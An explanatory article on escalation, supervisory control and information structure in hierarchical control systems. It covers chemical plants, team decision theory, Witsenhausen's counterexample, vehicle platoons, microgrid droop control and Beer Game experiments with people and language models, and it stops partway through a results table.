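# Escalation to people and access to information in hierarchical control systems

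## What is a hierarchical control system, and what does escalation mean?

A hierarchical control system arranges its controllers in levels. The lowest level acts directly on the physical process, by opening valves or turning motors. Each higher level sets goals for the level below it, covers more of the system and acts less often. Chemical plants, steelworks, water networks and aircraft all work this way, usually with people near the top. A lower level escalates when it passes a decision upward, or asks the level above for advice, instead of settling the matter itself.

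A person near the top can usually see more of the system than any single controller below. Whether that makes the person the better judge, and which decisions should therefore be escalated, depends on who decides and what they can see, two things that are easy to confuse.

### From the sensor to the scheduling office

The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant that control engineers have used as a common test case since the 1990s. Recycle streams connect its reactor to the vessels downstream, so a problem in one part of the plant later affects another. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) uses a version that provides 41 measurements and lets the controllers adjust 11 valves and the speed of the reactor's stirrer.

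The lowest controllers are proportional-integral loops. The simplest such loop compares one measurement with a setpoint (the target set by a higher level) and adjusts one valve based on the present error and the error accumulated so far. In Alhazmi's simulation, the loops do this every 36 seconds. A loop that controls the liquid level in one vessel measures that level but not changes in the feed two vessels upstream.

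Process engineers call the layer above the loops supervisory control. It works over minutes and implements an operating point by giving the loops their setpoints. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes its usual form, a model predictive controller, a program that uses a model of the plant to choose moves in advance. Above that, real-time optimisation looks for the most profitable operating point, over about an hour for one unit and a day for a whole site. The scheduling office decides over weeks what the site will make.

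When the office commits the plant to a different grade of product, that decision becomes a target for the optimiser, then setpoints, then valve positions. Control Global's *Plant-Wide Control Approach* describes a scheme in which each layer sends its decisions as setpoints to the layer below. Measurements pass upward and lose detail on the way up.

*Hierarchical Control Systems* (Findeisen, 1978) illustrates that loss with an imagined water network of many reservoirs. The top layer plans a year ahead and lumps the small reservoirs together or leaves them out. A middle layer plans the month in more detail, aiming for the amount of stored water that the year's plan sets for the end of the month. The bottom layer plans a single day and sets the outflow of every reservoir. After that day, the middle layer plans again from the water actually in store, since forecasts of rain and demand will have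 been wrong. The top layer can leave out detail because today's details have little influence on the distant future, and nobody could reliably predict next year's details anyway. The person at the top therefore has a wider view of the system than those lower down, but a less detailed one.

Findeisen's reasons for dividing control into levels are mostly about information. The parts of a system may be far apart, and sending information between them costs money, takes time and distorts the information. Local units can respond to a disturbance faster than a remote centre, and the system may survive the failure of one of them. But local units on their own do badly when the parts affect each other strongly, which is Findeisen's reason for adding a coordinator. In Findeisen's account, the higher levels define tasks and coordinate, but they "do not override" the decisions of the levels below.

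### What a supervisor does

That last rule describes normal operation, but human supervisors do override, and the classic account of their work includes this. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a US National Research Council workshop, define supervisory control in the strict sense as one or more people setting the initial conditions for a computer, adjusting it now and then and receiving information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop. This means the computer measures the effect of its own actions and corrects them without waiting for anybody. Their broad sense also includes a computer that only condenses data for a display, or that turns an operator's command into detailed actions with no immediate feedback. In both cases the operator sees and acts through the computer, and may not know which kind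 it is.

The name comes from an analogy with a boss who gives staff general directives. The staff work out the details and report summaries back. The supervisor works in a cycle: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it and make small adjustments, intervene if necessary, and learn something for the next plan. During monitoring, the automatic control keeps running, even if the supervisor adjusts a setpoint slightly. Intervening means interrupting the automatic control to stop a task or to handle an emergency by hand.

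Sheridan uses "supervisor" to mean a person, although the supervisory layer of a chemical plant is usually a program. Below, "supervisor" means a person unless otherwise noted.

Supervisors can be involved to very different degrees. A plant could require an operator to approve each change before it takes effect, which lets the operator block a bad action. It could let changes go through while the operator watches and steps in if something looks wrong, but then the operator has to notice the problem in time. Or it could leave the operator to other work and call only when the automation needs help, as in remote assistance for robotaxis, where the car keeps driving itself and a distant person gives advice. This last arrangement depends on the automation to detect its own difficulty, and the person called may not know what happened in the preceding ten minutes.

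The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control, reproduces a well-known scale of Sheridan's with ten levels of automation. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it ignores the human altogether. Some of the levels between correspond to the roles just described:

| Level | What the computer does |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | suggests one action |
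| 5 | carries out the suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | acts, then necessarily informs the person |
| 8 | acts, and informs the person only if asked |

The scale has no separate level for the person on call because it rates how a function works. An on-call arrangement works at level 7 or above for most cases, and at level 4 or below for the few that the automation refers to a person. The same system can therefore look highly automated or hardly automated, depending on which cases one counts.

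A single scale also doesn't show which part of the job the machine has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level of automation. A control room may automate the first two almost completely, so that the operator reads a computed trend instead of a row of gauges, but still leave the decision to the operator. The split is helpful because it separates what the decision-maker sees, which depends on acquisition and analysis, from the decision itself, so a designer can change either one without changing the other.

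### Escalation, override and monitoring

Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest case of intervention is a lift operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses "door open" as the doors close. This is an override, because the operator, without being asked, replaces a decision the door mechanism is already carrying out. If the mechanism had instead stopped halfway with an unclear sensor reading and sounded a buzzer, pressing the same button would have been a response to an escalation. An operator who watches the doors all afternoon and presses nothing is doing routine monitoring.

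In practice, an override depends on a supervisor noticing the problem, while an escalation depends on the controller detecting that it should not settle the case alone. A controller that is wrong without any sign of it will not escalate.

Changing a goal is different again. Alhazmi made an AI model the supervisor of the control loops in the simulated plant. The model could adjust nine setpoints, switch on control loops that engineers had built in advance, run approved procedures, do nothing or order a shutdown. It could not move a valve, so it could change a loop's goal but not overrule the loop on how far to open the valve. This is close to Findeisen's picture of a higher level that sets tasks and does not interfere in how they are carried out. A new alarm or a periodic check every two hours triggered the model. The alarm is a crude form of escalation, because it passes the matter up without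 a stated question, and the periodic check is monitoring.

Some designs restrict the operator's ability to override the system. According to the National Research Council, Airbus A320 pilots can override the flight computers' limits on manoeuvres only by turning off some of those computers. The Boeing 777 has soft limits, which the crew can override.

### Four cases, not two

Findeisen holds that the principles of a hierarchy are much the same for people and for computers, assuming that human decisions rest on "the same rational grounds". People who argue for keeping a person at the top usually reject this assumption and claim that the person has some judgement the machine lacks. However, the evidence they offer often compares a control-room operator who can see the whole plant with a controller that reads one gauge. The two differ both in being human or machine and in the information they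 have. Separating the effects of these differences requires at least four cases, with a person and a machine each given the whole-plant view and the single gauge in turn.

| | Local view | System-wide view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A machine decides | a loop that holds the level in one vessel | a program that reads measurements from the whole plant |
| A person decides | a field operator standing at one vessel | an operator in the control room |

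Write Q for the quality of the decisions in each case, however one chooses to measure it. The usual comparison goes diagonally across the table, from top left to bottom right, and the difference breaks into two parts:

Q(person, wide) − Q(machine, local) = [Q(person, wide) − Q(machine, wide)] + [Q(machine, wide) − Q(machine, local)]

The first bracket is the gain from using a person instead of a machine when both have the wide view. The second is the gain from giving a machine the wide view. The diagonal comparison gives only their sum. Suppose the operator gets 90 decisions in 100 right and the loop gets 70 (invented figures). These scores don't show how a machine with the operator's view would do. If it would also get 90, the whole gain came from the view, and if it would get 70, the whole gain came from the person. If it would get 95, the person is making things worse, and the plant would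 do better to send the wider information to a machine.

The comparison could instead go through a person with a local view, and the effect might then divide differently between the decider and the view. A wide view may be worth more or less to a person than to a machine, so there may be no single number for its value to both. Sheridan and Hennessy warn that a supervisor may be unable to absorb everything relevant to a decision even with access to all of it.

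Alhazmi's experiment shows that the diagonal comparison can mislead even when every decider is a machine. Each of its 39 runs covered 48 simulated hours. The basic loops alone kept the plant going in 24 runs, and in the other 15 the reactor pressure reached the limit at which the plant shuts itself down. When Claude Sonnet-5, a language model that reasons in steps before answering, was placed above the loops and given a summary of the whole plant, all 39 runs lasted to the end. The model's reasoning was not necessary for this result, because a script of nine fixed alarm-response rules also kept all 39 runs going with the same summary, permitted actions and safety checks on each action. A conventional advanced control scheme with no language model did so too.

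The reasoning made no visible difference on that measure, but it did on others. The model's final diagnosis of the fault was right in 26 of 39 runs, against 3 for the script. The model also acted needlessly in 9 of the 15 runs where the right thing was to leave the plant alone, while the script did so in 4. The comparison was imperfect because the model could also try out actions in a simulator before deciding. The script's success also doesn't prove that the view was what mattered, because the script and the model could both change setpoints and switch on extra loops, which the basic loops could not do themselves. What a decider is allowed to do is a third difference, and it tends to occur together with differences in reasoning and view.

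A smaller test in the same study kept the model and its powers fixed and changed only the summary. When the summary listed the target and measured product grades side by side, the model corrected the grade in 6 of 9 runs. When the summary also included the gap between them, the model corrected the grade in all 9 runs. The gap was not strictly new information, since it could be calculated from the two grades. A "view" therefore evidently has to include the form of the information as well as access to it.

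Alhazmi tested no human operators, so the bottom row of the table is empty for this plant. The forecasts were also better than any real control room's, because they started from the plant's exact state and included the current disturbance.

### What a decision costs

Choosing between the four cases requires more than counting right and wrong decisions. A supervisor can err by failing to act when the lower level is failing, or by acting when it is coping. Across the four model set-ups that Alhazmi tried, the models intervened in 40 of 60 runs that needed no intervention. The plant kept running in 39 of those. In the other, five moves that had each passed the safety check together drained a vessel and shut the plant down.

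Each level a question passes through adds delay, and a late decision can be worse than a prompt but mediocre one. Delay matters more in some systems than in others. In one of Alhazmi's scenarios, the composition of the feed changes at hour two and the pressure reaches its limit at about hour six, which leaves time to call somebody, whereas a car at a junction may leave only a second or two for a decision.

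Sheridan and Hennessy point out that a supervisor who distrusts the lower levels, rightly or wrongly, will spend a lot of time checking them, and past some point will prefer to do the job by hand. Caution in the machine also takes up the supervisor's attention. In a small pilot on four scenarios, Alhazmi added a conservative gate that restricted when one of the models could act on its own. The share of time the plant ran without being handed to an operator fell from 100 per cent to about 41 per cent. Whether this much caution is useful depends on what else the operator had to do.

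Loss of skill is the slowest of these problems to develop. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, warns in its human factors design standard that less active involvement may lead to slower responses in an emergency and, in the long run, to the loss of relevant knowledge or skills. A system that escalates only its hardest cases gives its supervisors little practice on ordinary ones. A 48-hour trial would not detect this loss of skill, nor would most experiments that compare a person with a machine on a single day.

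## What can a controller with only local information not do?

A local controller can fail because the readings it needs never reach it, and a better program or a person in its place would fail too. Economists and control theorists have worked out several such cases exactly. Their results hold for any decision maker who gets the same readings and can take the same actions.

### Teams that share a goal but not their information

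The formal study of these cases began with a simple kind of organisation that Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, called a team. Radner (2018) defines a team as several decision makers who share interests and beliefs but control different things and may base their decisions on different information. Team members have no private aims, so conflicts of interest can't explain a bad result. The remaining explanation is the information structure, meaning who knows what and when.

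Suppose two operators each run a pump, and together they must meet the water demand of two districts. The north operator knows how far demand in the north departs from the forecast, and the south operator knows the same for the south. The two departures are independent, each with a variance of 1, and the penalty is the square of the gap between total pumping and total demand. If each operator pumps what their own district needs, the penalty is zero, even though neither learns the total.

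Now the south pump breaks down. The north operator is as competent as before, but has to cover both districts while still knowing only the north's number. The best available rule is to pump for the north and stick to the forecast for the south, at an average cost of 1. A phone call from the south reporting its number would bring the cost back to zero.

A supervisor whose only advantage is a wider view can beat the best local rules by a limited amount. The limit is the lowest average cost that any set of rules can reach with the local readings, minus the lowest that the same team could reach if everybody knew everything. It can't be negative, because an ideal decision maker can ignore extra readings (real people sometimes can't). It is 0 while both pumps work and 1 after the breakdown.

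Missing information may also matter little because it is predictable. In *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, Arrow and Radner (1979) studied a team in which a resource manager with full information divides resources among many processes, and each process's own manager makes a further decision using only local information. If there are very many processes and they vary independently, their fluctuations should largely cancel out. A local manager who knows the averages can then estimate total demand quite well, so a full report would add little.

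Finding the best rules for a team is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case in reasonable time. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites Tsitsiklis and Athans for the proof. It also cites a result of Radner's for an easier case, in which the uncertain quantities follow bell curves and the costs are quadratic (they grow with the square of the error). At least one best set of rules is then linear, so each member multiplies their readings by fixed numbers. Radner's result also assumes that no member's action changes what another member sees, and many of the problems below arise when one does.

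### An unstable plant

In some plants the gap between local and wide information is the difference between control and no control at all. Let x be the distance of some quantity from its target, and suppose that it grows by itself at a rate equal to its size:

x′ = x + u1

Here x′ is the rate of change of x, and u1 is the action of station 1. Station 1 can act but has no sensor, while station 2 measures x exactly but cannot act. Without any action, x doubles every 0.69 time units and grows to about 148 times its initial size after five time units.

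Linear feedback means multiplying a reading by some number and using the result as the action. Station 1 has no reading to multiply, and station 2 cannot act on its result, so no choice of numbers changes the growth rate from +1. If station 2 sends its reading to station 1, station 1 can set u1 = −2x. Then x′ = x − 2x = −x, and the error falls below 1 per cent of its starting size within five time units.

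A plant's modes are its natural patterns of behaviour, each growing or decaying at its own rate. *On the stabilization of decentralized control systems* (Wang and Davison, 1973) introduced the term "fixed modes" for those whose rates local feedback can't change. The mode with growth rate +1 is fixed for the two stations until station 1 receives the reading.

Wang and Davison's main result is that if a mode is fixed, meaning that no local controller reacting only to its present readings can shift it, then no local linear controller that also uses past readings can shift it either. The designer can bring any other mode as close as they like to a chosen rate. Local linear controllers with unchanging rules can therefore stabilise a plant exactly when all its fixed modes die away by themselves. Alavian and Rotkowitz (2017), in *Constructive Stabilization and Pole Placement by Arbitrary Decentralized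 Architectures*, pointed out that the original proof had left out a difficult step. They gave a complete proof and extended it to any arrangement in which some controllers see some measurements and not others.

Alavian and Rotkowitz note that nonlinear controllers, or ones whose rules change over time, may face fewer fixed modes, which leaves a loophole in the theorem. A station that can act on the plant can send a message through it by disturbing it in a way that another station detects. *Network Coding meets Decentralized Control* (2013) develops this connection between stabilising a plant and the capacity of a communication network.

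The loophole doesn't help here because station 2 can't act. If the plant is run twice from starting values that differ by d, station 1 gets no measurements in either run, so there is no basis for acting differently. The difference between the runs grows as d·eᵗ whatever station 1 does, even if an excellent engineer without a gauge operates it instead of a relay.

Sending the reading helps only if it arrives soon enough. If it goes through a supervisor first and reaches station 1 late, the rule u1 = −2x keeps the plant stable only for delays below about 0.60 time units. With a longer delay, station 1 keeps correcting an error that has since changed, and x swings back and forth more and more widely. Once the delay reaches a full time unit, no fixed multiple of the late reading will stabilise the plant. A controller with a good model could still stabilise it by calculating the present value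 of x from the old reading and its own actions since then.

### Witsenhausen's counterexample

*A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (Witsenhausen, 1968) showed that when two controllers have different information, the best controllers are not always linear, even in the easier case where the system is linear, the noise follows a bell curve and the costs are quadratic. Engineers had conjectured that linear controllers would always be best in this case, but Witsenhausen pointed out that the proof covered only a single station with perfect memory.

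Controller A sees a starting value x0, which comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. It adds a correction u1, at a cost of k²u1², and the result is x1. Controller B then sees x1 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and subtracts a correction u2 free of charge. The square of whatever remains goes on the bill:

cost = k²u1² + (x1 − u2)²

A observes the state perfectly but is penalized for moving it, while B can move it without penalty but observes it poorly. The standard test case has k = 0.2 and σ = 5. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) gives the costs of the best linear rule (which may include a constant), Witsenhausen's own design and a rule found by numerical search. The other rows follow directly from the set-up.

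| Rule | A's cost | B's cost | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A cancels x0 completely | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| A does nothing, B estimates | 0 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Best linear rule | 0.002 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| Witsenhausen's two-value rule | 0.404 | 0.000002 | 0.404 |
| Rule from a numerical search | 0.132 | 0.035 | 0.167 |
| B also knows x0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under Witsenhausen's rule, A pushes every positive value to +5 and every negative value to −5. B then only has to tell +5 from −5, and with noise of size 1 it almost never gets that wrong. A's action both changes the state and signals it to B. A linear rule can't do this, because it only stretches or shrinks the range of values without sorting them into groups.

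The signalling can look wasteful. If x0 is 0.1, A pushes it to 5 and incurs a penalty of 0.96, although the value was already close to zero. A supervisor watching only A might well override the move. B would then get a reading near zero, treat it as a noisy +5 or −5, and usually miss by 4 or more. Anyone who wants to correct A needs to know how B will interpret the resulting reading.

Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, showed exactly when the best rule is linear, which had been unknown for decades. If σ is at most one half, a linear rule is best however heavily A's moves are penalised. Above that, a linear rule is best only when k reaches a threshold, which rises towards 2 as σ grows. At σ = 5 the threshold is about 1.98, so the standard case is well inside the nonlinear region. So is k = 1, which *General Decentralized Stochastic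 Optimal Control via Change of Measure* had still described as a case with a linear optimum. Lu and Li also proved that in the nonlinear region A's exact best rule lies outside a very broad class of well-behaved functions, which includes every function definable by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. A simple approximation may still be very close to optimal.

The last row of the table shows the loss caused by splitting the information. If B knew x0, A could leave the state alone and B could subtract it exactly. Ho and Chu (1972), in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*, showed more generally that the best rules are linear again, given the same assumptions about noise and costs, when the information structure is partially nested. This means that whenever one member's action affects what another member sees, the second also knows everything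 the first knew. A chain of command can meet this condition without communication between people at the same level if each member's information goes down the chain along with the effects of their actions.

Ho and Chu's condition also allows some delay, provided, roughly, that information travels between subsystems at least as fast as the effects of their actions. Two linked subsystems can exchange readings one step late if the effects of their actions also take one step to pass between them. If a third subsystem connects to the first only through the second, its readings can reach the first subsystem two steps late.

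Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, argue from earlier results that the core difficulty remains even when the controllers can send each other messages over a separate channel. Nor is the difficulty caused by assuming that the noise follows a bell curve. They changed that assumption, first by bounding the noise and then by letting an adversary choose the disturbance, and in both versions rules that sort values into groups can outperform linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor.

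### A line of cars

Engineers have wanted to run cars close together in lines so that more of them fit on motorways. Seiler, Pant and Hedrick (2004), in *Disturbance Propagation in Vehicle Strings*, analysed a line in which every car uses radar to stay a fixed distance behind the car ahead. This can work well for a single car following a leader, but it does not work well for a long line of cars.

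If the car ahead speeds up from 20 to 22 metres per second, the follower can't respond instantly, so the gap widens. The follower then has to drive faster than 22 metres per second for a while to restore the gap to its fixed length. The car behind it has to match a larger change in speed than the follower did, and it overshoots too.

Seiler and colleagues measure this with the gain, the ratio of one car's spacing error to that of the car ahead, for a disturbance that repeats at a given frequency. The gain is 1 for very slow disturbances. Mathematically, a controller that shrinks errors at some frequencies must enlarge them at others, so every linear controller that uses only the distance to the car ahead has a gain above 1 at some frequency. In their example, the gain peaks at 1.21 for a disturbance that repeats about every 6.8 seconds.

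At a gain of 1.2 per car, ten cars multiply an error by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. A half-metre error at the front becomes 3.1 metres, in a line where the intended gap is 5 metres. After twenty cars the formula gives 19 metres, which in practice means a collision or a car that has reached the limit of its engine or brakes. A test with two or three cars could easily miss the problem.

Seiler and colleagues' solution is to send every car the leader's position by radio, which also gives it the leader's speed. When the controller gives equal weight to the leader and to the car ahead, the peak gain falls from 1.21 to 0.605, and less than 1 per cent of an error is left after ten cars. Each car now receives the motion it is ultimately supposed to match directly, rather than through a chain of cars that each copy it imperfectly. Following only the leader would stop errors from spreading altogether, but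 a car would then respond poorly to trouble directly in front of it.

Sensing more neighbours does not always make up for missing information from further away. Seiler and colleagues also let each car sense the car behind it as well as the car ahead. When the controller gave both neighbours equal weight and did not accumulate past errors, the worst-case effect of disturbances still grew without limit as the line got longer. Information from further ahead does help. In *On Disturbance Propagation in Vehicular Platoons with Different Communication Ranges*, Wu, Zhang and Dimarogonas (2022) let each car receive information from r cars ahead in a line of n followers. Their bound on the largest spacing error scales with the square root of n/r, rounded up. For 16 followers, going from one car ahead to four halves that factor, from 4 to 2, so a car can get a useful part of the benefit of wider information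 without receiving it from the whole line.

Cars can also solve the problem without radio if each keeps a gap that grows with its own speed, by h metres for every metre per second. When the car ahead speeds up from 20 to 22 metres per second, the follower needs a gap 2h metres longer to travel at the new speed. It can let the gap open as the car ahead pulls away, and if h is large enough, it never needs to exceed 22 metres per second.

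Seiler and colleagues mention this remedy without working it out for their example, but the calculation is short. With the controller adjusted to the new spacing rule, the old gain is divided by the size of 1 + hs, where s stands for the frequency in the usual notation of control theory. Writing w for the square of the frequency, the squared gain becomes

(1 + 4w) / [(1 + h²w)(1 + 2w + 0.41w² + further positive terms)]

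Multiplying out the denominator gives 1 + (2 + h²)w plus positive terms. This is at least as large as the numerator at every frequency once h² is 2 or more, so a time gap of about 1.4 seconds stops the growth. The local controller succeeds because the longer gap makes its task easier, but at 20 metres per second the gap has to be some 28 metres longer than before, which gives up much of the road space that the tight line was meant to save.

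Cars on sale don't necessarily leave a large enough gap for how quickly they respond. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019) fitted models to commercial cruise control systems that adjust speed to the car ahead, and simulated lines of identical cars. Disturbances grew along the line, and for almost all the vehicles they grew faster at the shortest following setting than at the longest. In one simulation, the last car slowed below the minimum speed for its cruise control, and the driver had to take over. That handover is an escalation, but the driver would have had no way of knowing that the cause was at the front of the line. Orders in a supply chain can grow from one firm to the next in a similar way.

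### Droop control

Electricity grids have a local reading that carries news of the whole system. In a small grid cut off from the main network, several inverters (devices that feed in power from batteries or solar panels) have to share a load that none of them measures in full. Under droop control, each inverter lowers its frequency as it delivers more power:

f = f0 − mP

Here f0 is the nominal frequency, P is the inverter's own output and m is its droop coefficient, which the designer chooses. Once the grid settles, all the inverters run at the same frequency, so m times P must be the same for all of them.

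A grid with a nominal frequency of 50 hertz might have two inverters, a large one with m = 0.01 hertz per kilowatt and a small one with m = 0.02. If the load is 30 kilowatts, the large inverter delivers 20, the small one delivers 10 and the frequency settles at 49.8. If the load rises to 45, they deliver 30 and 15, and the frequency falls to 49.7. Neither receives a message from the other. Anyone who knows both coefficients could calculate the total load from the frequency at any wall socket. *Synchronization and Power Sharing for Droop-Controlled Inverters in Islanded Microgrids* (2012) proves that inverters share power in proportion when the designer sets the coefficients in proportion, and gives bounds on the loads the grid can serve.

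But the frequency carries this information only by deviating from its nominal 50 hertz. Engineers therefore add a slower secondary level that restores it. *Auxiliary Network-Enabled Attack Detection and Resilient Control of Islanded AC Microgrid* (2024) describes a version in which the inverters cooperate to do this. Restoring the frequency removes the signal they used to share the load, so they have to exchange messages instead. The 2012 scheme preserves the power sharing with a distributed averaging method, so the higher level needs neither a control room nor a person. *Dissipativity-Based Synthesis of Distributed Control and Communication Topology Co-Design for AC Microgrids* (2025) drops the droop rule and coordinates the inverters through direct communication. This avoids the usual trade-off between steady voltage and accurate power sharing, but it makes the grid dependent on its communication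 links.

The settled frequency is the same everywhere, so an inverter can't use it to locate the load or detect an overloaded cable between them. Protective relays, which disconnect equipment based on local readings, can even help a blackout spread.

Local information is enough when the controller's own readings, together with information it was given in advance, determine the right action accurately enough and in time. It can be enough for one fault in a vessel but not for another. Suppose a loop holds the liquid level by adjusting an inlet valve. If the feed weakens upstream, the level falls and the loop opens the valve, which is correct even though the loop has no information about the cause. If the vessel springs a leak, the level also falls and the loop again opens the valve, which sends more liquid into a leaking vessel. A program that compares the flow in with the flow out could tell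 the two faults apart, and so could a field operator who sees the puddle.

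## Does a wider view improve decisions, and does it matter who has it?

For an ideal decision maker working alone, extra information can't hurt. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision.

Suppose the level in a vessel is falling because of either a weak feed or a leak, which are equally likely. A field operator's instrument identifies the right cause 80 times in 100. The control room gets the same reading over a poor line that reverses it one time in ten, so the reading it receives is right 74 times in 100 (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). The field operator could make their own reading equally unreliable by reversing it at random one time in ten. The field operator can therefore do at least as well as the control room using these readings, whatever the consequences of a wrong repair.

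Blackwell calls source A more informative than source B if, for every set of actions and losses, every result attainable with B is also attainable with A. He proved that A is more informative whenever someone with A could produce B by adding random noise, without knowing the true state of the world. In 1951 he proved the converse only for problems with two possible states. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives the general version, for any decision maker who weighs evidence by the rules of probability.

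The theorem guarantees that a supervisor is at least as well informed as a local controller only if the supervisor receives everything the local controller receives, undistorted and on time. In Findeisen's water network, nobody can work out the level of one small reservoir from the top layer's total, or the total from one reservoir's level, so each view is better for some decisions.

The theorem also assumes that the decision maker knows how each reading relates to the truth, gives it the right weight, ignores it if it is useless, and does all this without effort or delay. Real people don't meet these conditions. Suppose one cue predicts the winner of a game correctly 80 times in 100 and another does so 60 times in 100. Somebody who sees only the better cue will be right 80 times in 100 on average, but somebody who sees both and uses the weaker cue for a random quarter of the games will be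 right only 75 times.

Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007), in *The illusion of knowledge*, found a loss of this kind in four experiments on predicting professional basketball games. All participants saw win records and the half-time score, and half also saw the team names. Knowing the names made basketball fans more confident, and they believed it improved their predictions, but it lowered accuracy because people relied less on the statistics. One reason was a tendency to bet on familiar teams against the odds. When the bets were real, fans who knew the names earned less money. The names were still useful information for fans who knew something about the teams, and an ideal predictor could only have gained from them.

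*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which extra information raised confidence more than accuracy. The paper attributes this to people not allowing for their limited ability to use the information. A supervisor given another screen may therefore feel surer without judging any better, though a display that weighs some of the information for them might help.

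### The Beer Game

Blackwell's guarantee applies to a single decision maker. When several people depend on each other, one person's reaction to new information changes the others' situation. The Beer Game, a simulated supply chain, is useful for studying this because both people and machines have played it, with local information and with a wider view.

A retailer buys beer from a wholesaler, who buys from a distributor, who buys from a manufacturer. Each week, every player receives a shipment and an order, ships what they can, and makes a single decision, which is how much to order from the supplier above. Unfilled orders go into a backlog. In the local version, players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what the final customers buy.

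Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, charged players 50 cents a week for each case in stock and a dollar for each case in backlog. An order took two weeks to reach the supplier, and the goods took two more weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier had run out. The manufacturer's production took three weeks.

Because of these delays, players can easily order the same beer several times. For example, a player who is four cases short might order four extra. The next week the stock is still four short because nothing has arrived, so a player who looks only at the stock orders another four, and does the same in each of the following two weeks. By the time the first extra cases arrive, the player has ordered 16 to fill a gap of four. The supplier sees a month of high orders, mistakes them for real demand and may overreact in the same way.

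Orders therefore tend to swing more widely at each step away from the customer, which is known as the bullwhip effect. Spacing errors grow in a similar way along a line of cars that each try to keep a fixed distance from the car ahead, but in the Beer Game a local rule can stop the order swings from growing.

Croson and Donohue removed the ordinary business reasons for the swings. Prices were constant, the manufacturer had unlimited capacity and nobody had to order in batches. All the players knew that weekly demand was equally likely to be any whole number of cases from 0 to 8. Under these conditions, the best rule is to keep the total of stock on hand and beer on order, less any backlog, at a fixed level. Once there, the player orders whatever the customer below has just ordered. The variance of orders (their average squared distance from the mean) is then about 6.7 all along the chain.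 Croson and Donohue give 5.33, which would be correct if demand could include fractions of a case.

A wider view still has some value in theory. Croson and Donohue cite earlier work showing that rules based on everybody's stock cost less than rules based on one's own. But neither kind of rule makes the swings grow, so for ideal players a wider view would lower costs without reducing the variance of orders.

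### What people did with the wider view

Croson and Donohue ran 11 teams of four business students with local information and 11 other teams with a bar chart of everybody's stock and backlog. The game lasted 48 weeks, though the players didn't know this in advance, and each player's bonus depended on the whole team's costs. The average variance of orders fell mainly at the far end of the chain:

| Role | Local information | Shared stock data | Reduction |
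| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retailer | 10.73 | 10.13 | 5.6% |
| Wholesaler | 18.56 | 16.98 | 8.5% |
| Distributor | 47.83 | 23.18 | 51.5% |
| Manufacturer | 57.95 | 36.37 | 37.2% |

Without the chart, the swings grew at 82 per cent of the links between neighbours, and with it they still grew at 69 per cent.

To find out why, Croson and Donohue estimated how each player's orders responded to stock and to beer already on order. An ideal player would order one case fewer for every extra case of either. On average, players with local information ordered 0.24 cases fewer for each case in stock and only 0.03 fewer for each case on order. With the chart, the figures were 0.19 and 0.03, and 42 of the 44 players still gave too little weight to beer on order. The chart didn't show shipments in transit, so players still couldn't see part of the beer on order on the screen.

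Croson and Donohue think the chart helped in another way. A manufacturer who receives a huge order can look at the stocks further down the supply chain and see whether anybody really needs the beer. The retailer, who already sees customer demand, learns much less from the manufacturer's stock. They therefore suggest that companies start by sharing the retailer's stock data with the manufacturer. The experiment didn't test this directly, since everyone got the same chart.

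Experience may reduce swings in orders without removing their cause. In an informal session, logistics professionals, many of whom already knew the game, played without the chart. Their orders swung less than the students' did, but 15 of 16 players neglected beer they had ordered but not yet received.

A much larger replication was less conclusive about the chart. *Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"*, by Katok and Hyndman, covers 260 students at the University of Texas at Dallas and 224 at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. With the chart, the median variance fell from 20.46 to 17.58 at Dallas and from 30.91 to 19.83 at Wisconsin. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the chart had no effect, was 0.221 at Dallas and 0.048 at Wisconsin. Katok and Hyndman call this a partial replication.

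In the original experiment, the median fell from 17.30 to 13.22. Croson and Donohue reported a p-value of 0.028, but Katok and Hyndman recalculated it from the original data as 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The lower figure matches a test for a difference in one direction only. All these tests treat the players as independent, but teammates react to each other's orders, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-values indicate.

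Both replication samples included a few players whose orders varied far more than the rest. At Wisconsin, the average variance was 1,148 without the chart and 4,647 with it, the opposite of the pattern in the medians. Katok and Hyndman handled the outliers in several ways and reached the same conclusion each time. In a real supply chain, though, one player with extremely variable orders could matter more than the typical player, and the median barely reflects such extremes.

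The wider view affects the typical player in the same direction in all three samples, so it probably helps people somewhat, but it still leaves them well above the 6.7 that a simple local rule could achieve.

### Language models in the same game

In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) replaced the students with language models. Four copies of one model ran each chain, either with or without everyone's stock and backlog data. Each set-up ran 32 times. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, while GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 answer more directly. The table gives the median variance of orders for people and models.

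| Players | Local information | Shared stock data | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students, original experiment | 17.30 | 13.22 | 0.056 |
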